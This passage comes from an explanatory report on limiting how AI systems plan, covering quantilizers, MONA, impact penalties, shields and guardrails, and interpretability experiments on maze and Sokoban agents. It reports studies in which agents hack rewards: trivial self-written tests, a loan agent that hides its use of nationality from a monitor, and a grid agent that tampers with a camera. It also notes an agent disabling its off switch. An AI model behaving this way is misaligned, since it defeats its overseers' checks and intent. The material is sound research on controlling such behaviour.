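The bound covers one decision. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions and each independently carries a 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one harmful plan is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring this down to 1%, the risk per decision would have to be about 0.001%. In the example, picking a permitted plan at random already carries that much risk, so the planner could not favour any permitted plan over another.

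The limit is weaker when harm takes several steps. Suppose three particular bookings in a row would be harmful together, and a human would make each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The human would make all three about once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each booking separately from the top 1% can make each one 100 times as likely, which raises the chance of the whole sequence by a factor of a million, to 1 in 1,000. Applying the quantilizer once to whole sequences would keep the factor at 100, but this would also limit how strongly the planner could select for better plans over the entire task.

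MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming the harms are independent of one another. It also gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so the computation is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation.

### What the bound assumes

Quantilization needs a base distribution that is already safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to taking a random apple, without having to inspect it, from a large heap that contains one rotten one. It also asks how a designer could estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. If 1% of the base distribution is harmful, the bound on the probability of harm when sampling from the top 1% is 100%, which guarantees nothing. This could easily happen when a trained network proposes the plans, because the network may already do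 most of the selecting as it writes them.

The planner must also obey the limit. Engineers can ensure this for best-of-n selection without looking inside the network, because ordinary software draws the samples and they can set n. It is harder to check when a trained network compares the options internally. A planner might also obey the limit but defeat its purpose by handing the task to a maximiser. MIRI answers that humans rarely do this, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour will rarely do it either. If a human would do so once in ten million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 100,000.

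A less obvious assumption is that whatever the score leaves out can only make a plan worse. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what follows if this is false. Suppose half of a human's plans have an uncounted benefit of 100 and the other half an uncounted harm of 100. These average to zero, so the human looks safe. But if the score favours the harmful half, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will cause an uncounted harm of 100 every time. When uncounted benefits and harms have no limit, only copying the human keeps a guarantee.

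Carey also compared quantilizers, plain imitation and maximising agents on three simple control tasks, each with a score that differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated robot had to move forward but was scored on leaning forward, and the maximising agent leaned until it fell over. In all three tasks, the maximisers exploited the score and the quantilizers beat them. Only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat imitation, and only on the robot task, which had 3,835 human attempts to learn from. On a driving task with 901 attempts and a pinball game with 380, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The pinball game was the only task that met the conditions of the proof, so the method did not work best where the guarantee applied. One reason may be a shortage of data, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games.

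### Limiting how far ahead rewards count

A quantilizer limits how selectively a planner chooses. Designers can also limit how much the planner cares about the distant future, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

present value = γᵗ × reward received t steps from now

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 fifty steps away has a present value of about 0.5. With γ = 0.99, its present value is about 60. If starting a plan to get that reward carries an immediate penalty of 1, only the planner with γ = 0.99 will pursue it.

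Discounting makes long plans less attractive without ruling them out. If the distant reward is 1,000 instead of 100, it is worth about 5 even at γ = 0.9, and the plan becomes worthwhile again. A hard cutoff avoids this by giving no weight to anything beyond a fixed number of steps. Neither prevents a harmful plan that brings its reward immediately, like the expensive non-stop flight.

### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

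At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a hard cutoff in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes steps that together, but not individually, earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA reinforces it according to:

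immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later. An agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. If it prepares a trick that works two steps later, it gets no reward at the time unless the overseer likes the preparation.

The team tried this in three environments. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that called the sorting function. It earned less of the measured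 reward but did better on tests the researchers had held back. The two training methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether reward for the code also reinforced the way the model had written the tests.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the rewarded decision, while cash flow matched it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a match and −1 for a mismatch, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher, although a monitor that read the ordinary agent's summaries found almost no mention of nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the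 ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply and the MONA agent's stayed the same.

The monitor does not seem to have taught the ordinary agent to hide what it was doing. In one run the team accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the results barely changed. *MONA three month later*, the team's follow-up post, suggests that earlier safety training had already made such mentions unlikely. If so, a behavioural safeguard had stopped the agent from mentioning nationality but not from using it.

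The third environment is a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera should end the episode after the first box, but the agent can interfere with the camera and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data the DeepMind team released, that ordinary training produced reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also varied the planning horizon on this grid and found that longer horizons made hacking more common. A longer horizon was safe when the cheat took more steps, but outside a toy problem nobody knows how many steps the shortest cheat takes.

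### Where MONA stops working

MONA depends on approval based on judgement rather than results. When the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion in the loan task with the outcome of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job, reward hacking came back. A prediction market would have a similar problem, because traders might correctly predict a high reward without anyone noticing that the agent would earn it by cheating.

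Human judgement is expensive, so Heath replaced ideal approval with small classifiers that learned to predict it. The best of these runs showed no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. This is weak evidence for safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Training also lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run.

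MONA does not prevent cheating in a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the stored answers. An agent trained with MONA may also miss some good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the method could have produced Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. The agent can still outperform the people it learns from. If approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn from that point on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The team judged in 2025 that the systems of the time probably did not need MONA.

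A shorter planning horizon does not always make an agent safer or weaker. The paper constructs a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. An agent can also take the first step of a cheat without planning the rest, because that step earns a high reward by itself. The team therefore claims that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacking, not that it makes such hacking impossible.

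On the grid, some agents were explicit planners, and the cutoff limited their planning directly. With Gemini, the cutoff limited only how training assigned credit. In that case MONA is a behavioural safeguard, like ordinary safety training, and it does not settle how far ahead the resulting network plans. Language models, for example, learn by predicting one token at a time but still write coherent paragraphs.

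### Penalties for side effects

Impact penalties try to limit a plan's footprint on the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe their general form:

total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalised. The penalty should be large enough to stop an agent from breaking a vase to save a few seconds, but small enough to let it break eggs for an omelette.

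Relative reachability measures the options an agent has lost by comparing the states it could reach from the baseline with those it can reach now, and averaging the losses. If the agent could have reached ten states and pushing a box into a corner leaves only four, the penalty is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. If pushing the box aside loses only one state, the penalty is 0.1. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, would penalise both pushes equally.

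Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces states with a set of other goals the agent might have had. For each goal r, V_r is the most reward the agent could collect from a given state:

d = average over r of |V_r(baseline state) − V_r(actual state)|

The hope is that an action which barely changes the agent's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will also leave alone the things people care about.

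Much depends on the baseline, and each obvious choice creates a bad incentive.

| Baseline | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent prevents changes that others cause | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own work | It saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects the reward, then puts the vase back |
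| The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | The penalty misses delayed effects | It puts a vase on a belt and the vase breaks later |

Designers can fix the last problem by simulating what would happen next with and without the action. With that fix, relative reachability and attainable utility avoided the bad behaviour in all three small grid environments where Krakovna and colleagues tested them.

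Comparing an action's effects with those of doing nothing also penalises too little when doing nothing would be disastrous. When a car is on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so an agent that spills coffee on the seat receives no penalty. In another test, penalties that counted only lost options led the agent to disable its off switch. Penalties that also counted gained options avoided this, but they discourage useful changes. Calculating the penalty exactly requires comparing every pair of states and simulating the environment, which isn't feasible for anything much more complex than a grid.

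An impact penalty also lacks the quantilizer's protection against errors in how it measures impact. The agent still maximises, so it will favour plans whose harm the measure does not count, just as it favours plans that a filter does not block.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Their method replaces the alternative goals with overseers, which may be smaller models or simple safety checks. Each overseer scores every candidate action and a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores, and a number λ sets its weight. After each action, the method updates the weight:

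new λ = old λ + η × (violation − α)

Here η is a step size, α is the violation rate that the operator will tolerate, and the violation term is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it did not. With η = 1 and α = 0.05, a violation raises λ by 0.95 and a safe action lowers it by 0.05. These changes cancel out when one action in 20 is a violation, which is the target rate. The guarantee holds whatever situations the agent meets, as long as a high enough λ makes the agent fall back on a safe default.

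Overman and Bayati tested this on software-repair tasks, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent whose aims were deliberately bad, and on text-based games that record unethical acts. Violation rates closely matched the targets in both. But the method becomes more cautious only after someone has observed a violation, so it suits harms that an operator can detect and tolerate occasionally.

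## Systems designed with a separate planner

Quantilizers, planning horizons and impact penalties are easiest to apply when a system has a planner that engineers can inspect and adjust. Many robots and game-playing programs have such a planner.

Some robots plan from camera images. Engineers give the robot a picture of the goal, such as a cube in a certain place. One network turns this picture and the current camera view into vectors. A world model then predicts how the current vector would change under any sequence of actions, and the planner looks for the sequence whose predicted vector is closest to the goal's. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied planners that do this in rounds. Each round samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best scores, and centres the next round's samples on those. After 30 rounds, the planner has compared 9,000 candidates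 for a single plan. In normal use, the robot carries out part of the plan, takes a new camera image and replans.

Engineers can restrict each step of this loop.

| Step | Possible restriction | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose actions | Exclude some candidates | Plans that contain an excluded action | Harmful plans made of permitted actions |
| Predict outcomes | Withhold information from the world model | Plans that depend on that information | Harm that the system causes without foreseeing it |
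| Score outcomes | Add a cost for predicted harm | Plans whose added cost outweighs their benefit | Harm that the model fails to predict or the cost fails to measure |
| Choose a plan | Limit the search's depth or the number of candidates | Plans that pay off only beyond the limit | Harmful plans that are short or come up early |
| Act | Check the chosen action and fall back on a safe default | Actions that the check recognises as harmful | Harm spread over several actions that each pass |

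Withholding information can cause harm as well as prevent it. If engineers keep visa rules out of the travel agent's world model, the agent can't plan ways around those rules, but it may send a traveller through a country that won't let them in.

Limiting search depth can make a planner useless for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose the only road to a town first leads away from it, around a bay. A planner that looks a few steps ahead and scores each position by its straight-line distance from the town will stay where it is. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Aim Short to Reach Far* that a planner can get stuck this way even when every prediction is exact and the search finds the best short plan. They gave a planner nearby targets, taken from recordings of earlier trips, and left its world model unchanged. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 9.2% to 59.8%. On every task,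 two rounds of search towards a nearby target beat thirty rounds towards the final goal. A cap on search may therefore restrict a planner very little if another program supplies it with good intermediate targets.

### Habits that outlast the search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combines a trained network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network's policy suggests moves, and its value estimate rates positions. The search follows the suggestions several moves deep and concentrates on moves that keep scoring well. AlphaZero needs a perfect simulator of the game's rules, while its successor MuZero learns a world model and searches with that. The textbook chapter on MuZero in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the network learns to suggest the moves that the search selected, and its better suggestions then improve the next search.

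A network keeps what it learned from search after the search is switched off, but how much ability remains depends on the network. The system in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) has a rating of 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move and 1,658 when it plays its policy's first choice without searching. By the standard rating formula, the weaker version would score about one point in 9,600 games against the stronger one. Most of the gain comes from the earlier increases in search, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points.

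Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, loses much less strength without search. A bot that used only its policy reached ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) places this below the best humans but far above most amateurs. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes another Leela network, BT4, as playing at grandmaster level without any search. Ratings from different pools of players aren't directly comparable, but that can't explain such a large gap between these systems.

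Search at run time makes little difference in many tasks. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) removed and altered parts of MuZero and found that search helped mainly during training, by giving the policy better examples to learn from. Search at run time helped strongly in only two of the environments, Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum, and a small version of Go.

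A developer who wants a search limit to reduce what a system can do therefore has to apply it during training too, and even this may not be enough. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) takes a Leela network that learned from search and trains it further on games it plays without searching, rewarding it only for results. A network can also develop its own planning during training, which a limit on the external search would not restrict.

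Removing the policy's influence on the search is also risky. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) replaced the policy's move probabilities with equal weight on every move, so that the search explored freely. With MuZero's learned world model, this worked to some extent on a pole-balancing task but failed completely on a lunar-landing task and the video game Breakout. The paper suggests that the policy normally keeps the search away from states where the world model is wrong.

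### Plans that exploit errors in the world model

A planner keeps the candidates with the best predicted results. Some of these are good, but others only look good because the world model is wrong about them. A longer search gives the planner more chances to find candidates that the model wrongly rates as good.

Tian and colleagues measured this by running the planner's current best plan in a simulator after every round. In one task, a dot has to pass through a door in a wall. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the results predicted by the world model kept improving. In a typical failure, the model predicted that the dot would reach the goal, but the dot ended up on the wrong side of the wall. The team tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an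 earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%.

The obvious action-level remedy is to keep every action within the range that the world model saw in training. On the wall task, this cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16%, because the bad plans there combined ordinary actions in ways that the model mispredicted. Looking for suspicious predictions didn't help much either, because the predicted cost separated good plans from bad ones about as well as chance.

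A consistency check inside the planner did work. A small extra network estimates what movement would have produced the predicted states. If the plan's actions add up to a different movement, the planner adds a penalty to the plan's score. On the wall task, success after 30 rounds of search rose from 39% to 76%, and planning took at most 3.1% longer across the tasks. Stopping the search at its best round, without the check, would have given 56%. This is good evidence that a change inside a planner can catch errors that a limit on individual actions misses. But the errors were failures to reach a goal, and none of the plans was an attempt to get past a safeguard. The check is also one more term in the score, so a stronger search might exploit it too.

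Nobody should expect to remove such errors entirely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round:

J_model(π) > J_model(π′), but J_real(π) < J_real(π′)

Here a policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The paper proves that, on large sets of policies, a model must either rank all of them correctly, rate them all equally, or rank at least one pair in the wrong order. The result doesn't show that a planner will find the wrongly ranked pair, or that anyone will be hurt if it does.

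The paper also derives a safe horizon, a number of steps within which misrankings stay below a chosen size. This gives designers a reason to limit planning depth even if harmful plans aren't especially long, because the model's errors have fewer steps over which to add up.

Designers can also improve the model in the situations where the planner uses it. *SAFER* (2026), a planner for self-driving cars, also tends to favour plans that rely on the model's errors outside the training data. To correct this, *SAFER* stages the failures offline, has an expert label them, and retrains the model on the situations that the planner reaches. This works only for failures that somebody thinks to stage or that the car can survive.

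### Guardrail costs and shields

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has proposed building AI systems around this kind of loop and putting safety into the score. A guardrail cost is a term that designers fix in advance and that the planner has to minimise along with the cost of the task:

total cost = task cost + β × predicted violation

Unlike a filter, a guardrail cost affects the search from the beginning, so the planner can look for a good plan that is also safe. It has the same form as the penalties in Arbital's story about the AI that makes people happy, and likewise misses harms that no term covers. It also depends on the world model, because a violation that the model fails to predict adds no penalty. With a finite β, the planner may even choose a plan that it predicts will cause a violation, if the benefit is large enough.

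*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel et al., 2026) compared a penalty of this kind with a hard limit. Simulated vehicles had to park using overhead images without hitting anything or leaving the permitted area, and a tractor-trailer also had to avoid jackknifing. One planner added a large penalty whenever its world model predicted a collision. It still broke a safety rule in 36.5% of runs with a car, 41.7% with a tractor-trailer and 12.5% with a car in a photorealistic car park.

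The hard limit was a shield, which in reinforcement learning is a separate component that checks what an agent proposes and substitutes something safe if the check fails. This one checks whether, after each step of a plan, the vehicle could still brake to a stop without breaking a rule. It keeps the plan up to the last step that passes and replaces the rest with braking. The planner applies the shield to every candidate during the search and again to the final plan, because an average of several safe plans can be unsafe.

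The shield also allows for mistakes in the world model. The team compared the model's predictions with what happened on 1,000 recorded drives that were not in its training data, and took the largest scaled error from each drive. The 951st smallest of these errors sets a margin around every predicted position, so about 95% of new drives should stay inside it. A plan passes only if every position within the margin is safe.

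With the shield, none of 288 runs broke a rule. The penalty planner also predicted motion differently, so the same system without its shield is a better comparison. On the tractor-trailer task, removing the shield raised unsafe runs from none to 34.4% and lowered successful parking from 82.3% to 60.4%. Removing only the margin caused some unsafe runs in two of the three settings.

Zero violations in 288 runs is compatible with a true violation rate of about 1%. The formal guarantee is weaker than the test result, at 95% for a plan that the vehicle follows without replanning. It also assumes that new drives resemble the recorded ones and that the system doesn't underestimate the obstacles. The shield also needs a list of things to avoid and a safe fallback action. A parking car can always brake, but an agent halfway through a business negotiation may have no equivalent action.

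### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, wants to separate prediction from choice much more completely. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build a system called Scientist AI. It would answer questions about the world, including what an action would cause, but have no preference about what happens. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed using it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's candidate action is to cause harm. Scientist AI is a world model without a planner, and any choosing happens in ordinary, auditable code around it, which the designers call the scaffold.

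In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out a formal safety argument. They worry that a network which learns to imitate human writing will pick up human drives along with human knowledge, so their design labels its training data to separate claims from facts. "This medicine works" enters as "someone claimed that this medicine works", with a source and a date. Only things like measurements and proofs enter as facts. Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. The data are fixed before each training run, so if the predictor forecasts a bank run and the forecast causes one, it gets no credit in that training run.

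Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail asks the predictor how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). It withholds the answer if

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ α

If an answer raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the difference is about 0.69, so a threshold of α = 0.5 blocks it. If an answer raises the chance from 40% to 45%, the difference is only about 0.20, so it passes, though the increase in probability is fifty times as large. The rule therefore suits harms that would be very rare without the AI, such as the catastrophes the paper mainly addresses.

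The central theorem concerns the predictor itself, and whether training might happen to produce a dangerous one:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

A predictor is dangerous if using it would raise the log-odds of the harm above a set limit despite the guardrail. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained networks at any level of training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small.

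Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a catastrophe would need many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail should have stepped in at 100 moments for each user. If one predictor in 100 makes each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. In a real network, the mistakes would probably be far from independent, because a single tendency to underrate a certain kind of harm could produce all of them. They reply that training gives no signal that favours such a pattern. This is a reason to expect C to be small, but nobody can calculate R or C in practice. Researchers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not show that R is small.

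A harder objection is that the trained predictor might contain a hidden planner that gives honest-looking answers while steering events. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor can reason through written statements and use their estimated probabilities to reach its answer. A hidden planner would then have to show up in those statements or keep making serious errors. They concede that a network could hold beliefs it can't express in words, so their reply only partly meets the objection.

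The theorem also leaves out agents built on top of the predictor, where exploitation could return. A scaffold that searches for an effective action that passes the guardrail does what the robot planner did with its world model. The harder it searches, the more likely it is to find an action whose harm the predictor underestimates. The paper says its definition of harm needn't be perfect, because only the guardrail and the analysis use it. That reasoning may hold for training the predictor, but an agent that selects among approved actions puts the definition under the pressure that the paper admits would be very hard to withstand.

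Bengio and colleagues leave empirical tests of the design to future work. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These would first be used to check the actions of models such as Claude and Gemini, for which the guardrail would be an action-level restriction.

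LawZero has published an experiment testing whether existing language models can locate interventions on their own activations. Researchers disturbed a model's activations at one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters easily identified it, often with perfect accuracy. The disturbances were random noise and deleted activations, so it is still unclear whether models would detect careful steering as easily.

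### Plans that an agent writes down

A language agent can write out its plan before acting. An agent that books travel, for example, might write that it will compare fares, hold two seats, ask the traveller to choose, and pay. A person or another program can then reject the plan or one of its steps. Reviewing a written plan is much easier than finding a plan in activations, and it can catch steps that are harmful only in combination.

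The written plan is an output, so checking it is a behavioural safeguard. The network may choose its actions for reasons the plan leaves out. The check restricts the agent's actions only if ordinary software carries out the approved steps and nothing else. This makes the agent inflexible. If one of the seats it planned to book sells out, for example, it needs a new plan and a new approval.

Checking a plan also requires predicting its consequences. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict the consequences of one action at a time. Four models worked on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. In one version, a model forecast the consequences of each proposed action, and the agent could choose whether to read the forecast. In another, the system blocked actions with a bad forecast and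 made the agent revise them.

On the office tasks, blocking raised all four models' safety scores by about 3 to 10 points out of 100. Task completion fell by more than 8 points for one model and barely changed for another. On the household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20% to 33% for one model and fell for the other three. Blocking used about six times as many tokens on the office tasks and three times as many on the household tasks.

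Forecasts helped less when agents could choose whether to consult them. Office agents that consulted one changed their action about nine times in ten, but at most a fifth of the changes that the researchers assessed improved safety. Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent stop and reconsider. Risk forecasts also became much less reliable further ahead, which is a problem for checking whole plans because the harm may come at the end.

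### The cost in capability

For robots, a separate planner can be worth having for its performance alone. Kim and colleagues also tested a large pretrained model that turns images directly into actions, after training it further on parking. It parked the car every time in replayed episodes from its training data, but only 15.6% of the time in new situations. The system with a planner succeeded 75.0% of the time without its shield and 84.4% with it. The only drawback of this design measured in these tests was that it took more computing time.

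However, the result covers a narrow task, with a world model trained on about 12,000 parking episodes and three kinds of accident to avoid. A general assistant would need, for example, a world model that predicts how a client will react to an email and a score that measures how good a contract is. Nobody has shown that a system built this way can match the general models that companies sell now, which are mostly single networks trained to do everything. Bengio and colleagues argue that accuracy and safety support each other in their design, but they have not yet tested such a system.

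A developer of a general model can instead add a guardrail to its existing product, which uses extra tokens and leaves some tasks unfinished. Rebuilding the model around a separate planner would cost far more, and the developer would still have to decide how strongly the planner may search. Search added almost 1,600 rating points to the self-play chess system. If it helps nearly as much in commercial work, a company that limits search will lose customers to one that does not, unless regulators or insurers require both to limit it.

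## Experiments on small trained agents whose plans can be read

When a network has no separate planner, engineers have to find a plan inside it before they can restrict that plan. Researchers have done this in a few small game-playing networks. They changed the activations or weights that seemed to hold a goal or a plan, then observed what the network did.

### A maze agent that looks for cheese

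Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that navigates mazes to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as how far the cheese is from the corner, correctly predicted in 82.4% of mazes whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

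The network is convolutional, so its layers store activations in grids, called channels, that line up with the picture of the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 in all. The team looked through these channels and found 11 whose high values appear where the cheese is, even when it moves.

To test whether the network uses these channels, the team replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. They recorded the agent's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, that action changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action still changed in 11%, so the channels carry a little information about things other than the cheese.

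The team then set a single activation in one of the channels to +5.5 and let the rest of the network run as usual. The agent often walked to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation and ignored the real cheese. Of the experiments on small agents, this is the closest to Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search. But the agent sometimes ignored the edited location, as it sometimes ignores cheese, and it was harder to redirect to places far from its usual route to the top right.

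The team scored each edit by how likely the agent was to go straight to the chosen square, using the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps on the way:

path score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647 on small mazes, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. At a constant 0.647 per step, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a wasted move about 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so about 2.6% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the team did not find.

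In another experiment, the team steered the agent with a "cheese vector", computed by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. An engineer who finds a vector that strengthens a tendency therefore can't assume that subtracting it will weaken that tendency.

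Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal, but the channels could equally be part of a world model. The edited agent may still be looking for cheese but have the wrong location for it. Similarly, someone could send the travel agent to Porto by changing its instructions or by making it believe that the client's meeting had moved there. The difference matters for retargeting because the experiment changed where the agent went without giving it anything else to look for. The study also doesn't show that the agent compares routes before choosing one, so it may have no search process to retarget.

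### A plan made of arrows

The evidence of planning is much better for agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a design for such agents called the DRC, a convolutional network with a memory. The usual version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It has no built-in planner or world model and learns only from reward, yet it solves more puzzles when it has extra time before its first move.

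Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC agent. They guessed that it would store two facts about every square of the board:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square later and, if so, from which direction.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off this square later and, if so, in which direction.

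Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. These values depend on what the agent will do, so they can't be read directly off the board. A linear probe could read them from the 32 activations that a layer stores for each square, and did far better than a probe given only the board. Drawn on the board as arrows, the probe's predictions mostly join up into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When the team made the agent wait for five turns, the arrows matched its later moves more closely.

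To find out whether the agent follows these arrows, the team changed them:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the set of 32 activations for one square, and w is the vector that the probe learned for one value, such as "left" or "never". This is steering, applied to one square at a time. The team built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The team added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

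| Layer edited | Agent walks the long path | With random vectors | Box goes the long way | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most columns, and their results varied widely between sets. Disturbing the short route in almost any way may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. Although the 98.8% figure is higher, the box result at layer 3 is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never produced it.

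Weak edits left the plan unchanged, and very strong ones pushed the activations so far from their normal range that steering failed. The edits also worked less well without the "never" part, especially for the agent's own path.

The "never" edit is the nearest thing in this study to a restriction, since it removes squares from the plan. But it has the weakness of any list of exclusions, because the agent still has to get the box to a target and finds another way. Bush and colleagues saw the same thing when they changed the board instead of the activations, putting a wall across a route that the agent had already planned. In their examples, the arrows changed to show a different route to the same target. A wall works like an action-level restriction, and the agent responds as Arbital's article on the nearest unblocked strategy predicts.

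Edits can also make an agent more capable. In a further 200 levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box at the far end. The agent solved none of these without extra time. When the team added an arrow to its plan, either leading into the corridor or pushing the first box aside, the agent could solve levels it had otherwise failed. The edit did planning the agent had not had time to do. Access intended for restricting an agent's plans can therefore also be used to improve them.

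### How far ahead the agent plans

Levels with corridors also show that the agent of Bush and colleagues can plan further ahead when it has more computing time. It needed no extra turns to solve at least half the levels with a corridor 2 squares long, two extra turns when the corridor was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. The plan spreads back from the far end of the corridor, and the agent has no reason to keep the entrance clear until the plan gets there.

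This suggests that an engineer could easily limit planning, even without being able to read the plan, by giving the agent fewer passes through its layers for each move. However, a DRC agent remembers its unfinished plan from one move to the next. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes how these agents often pace before they start pushing boxes, and how their plans change faster while they pace. Fewer passes per move would slow such an agent's planning, but the agent could make up the time by pacing for longer, so the limit would have to cover the number of moves too.

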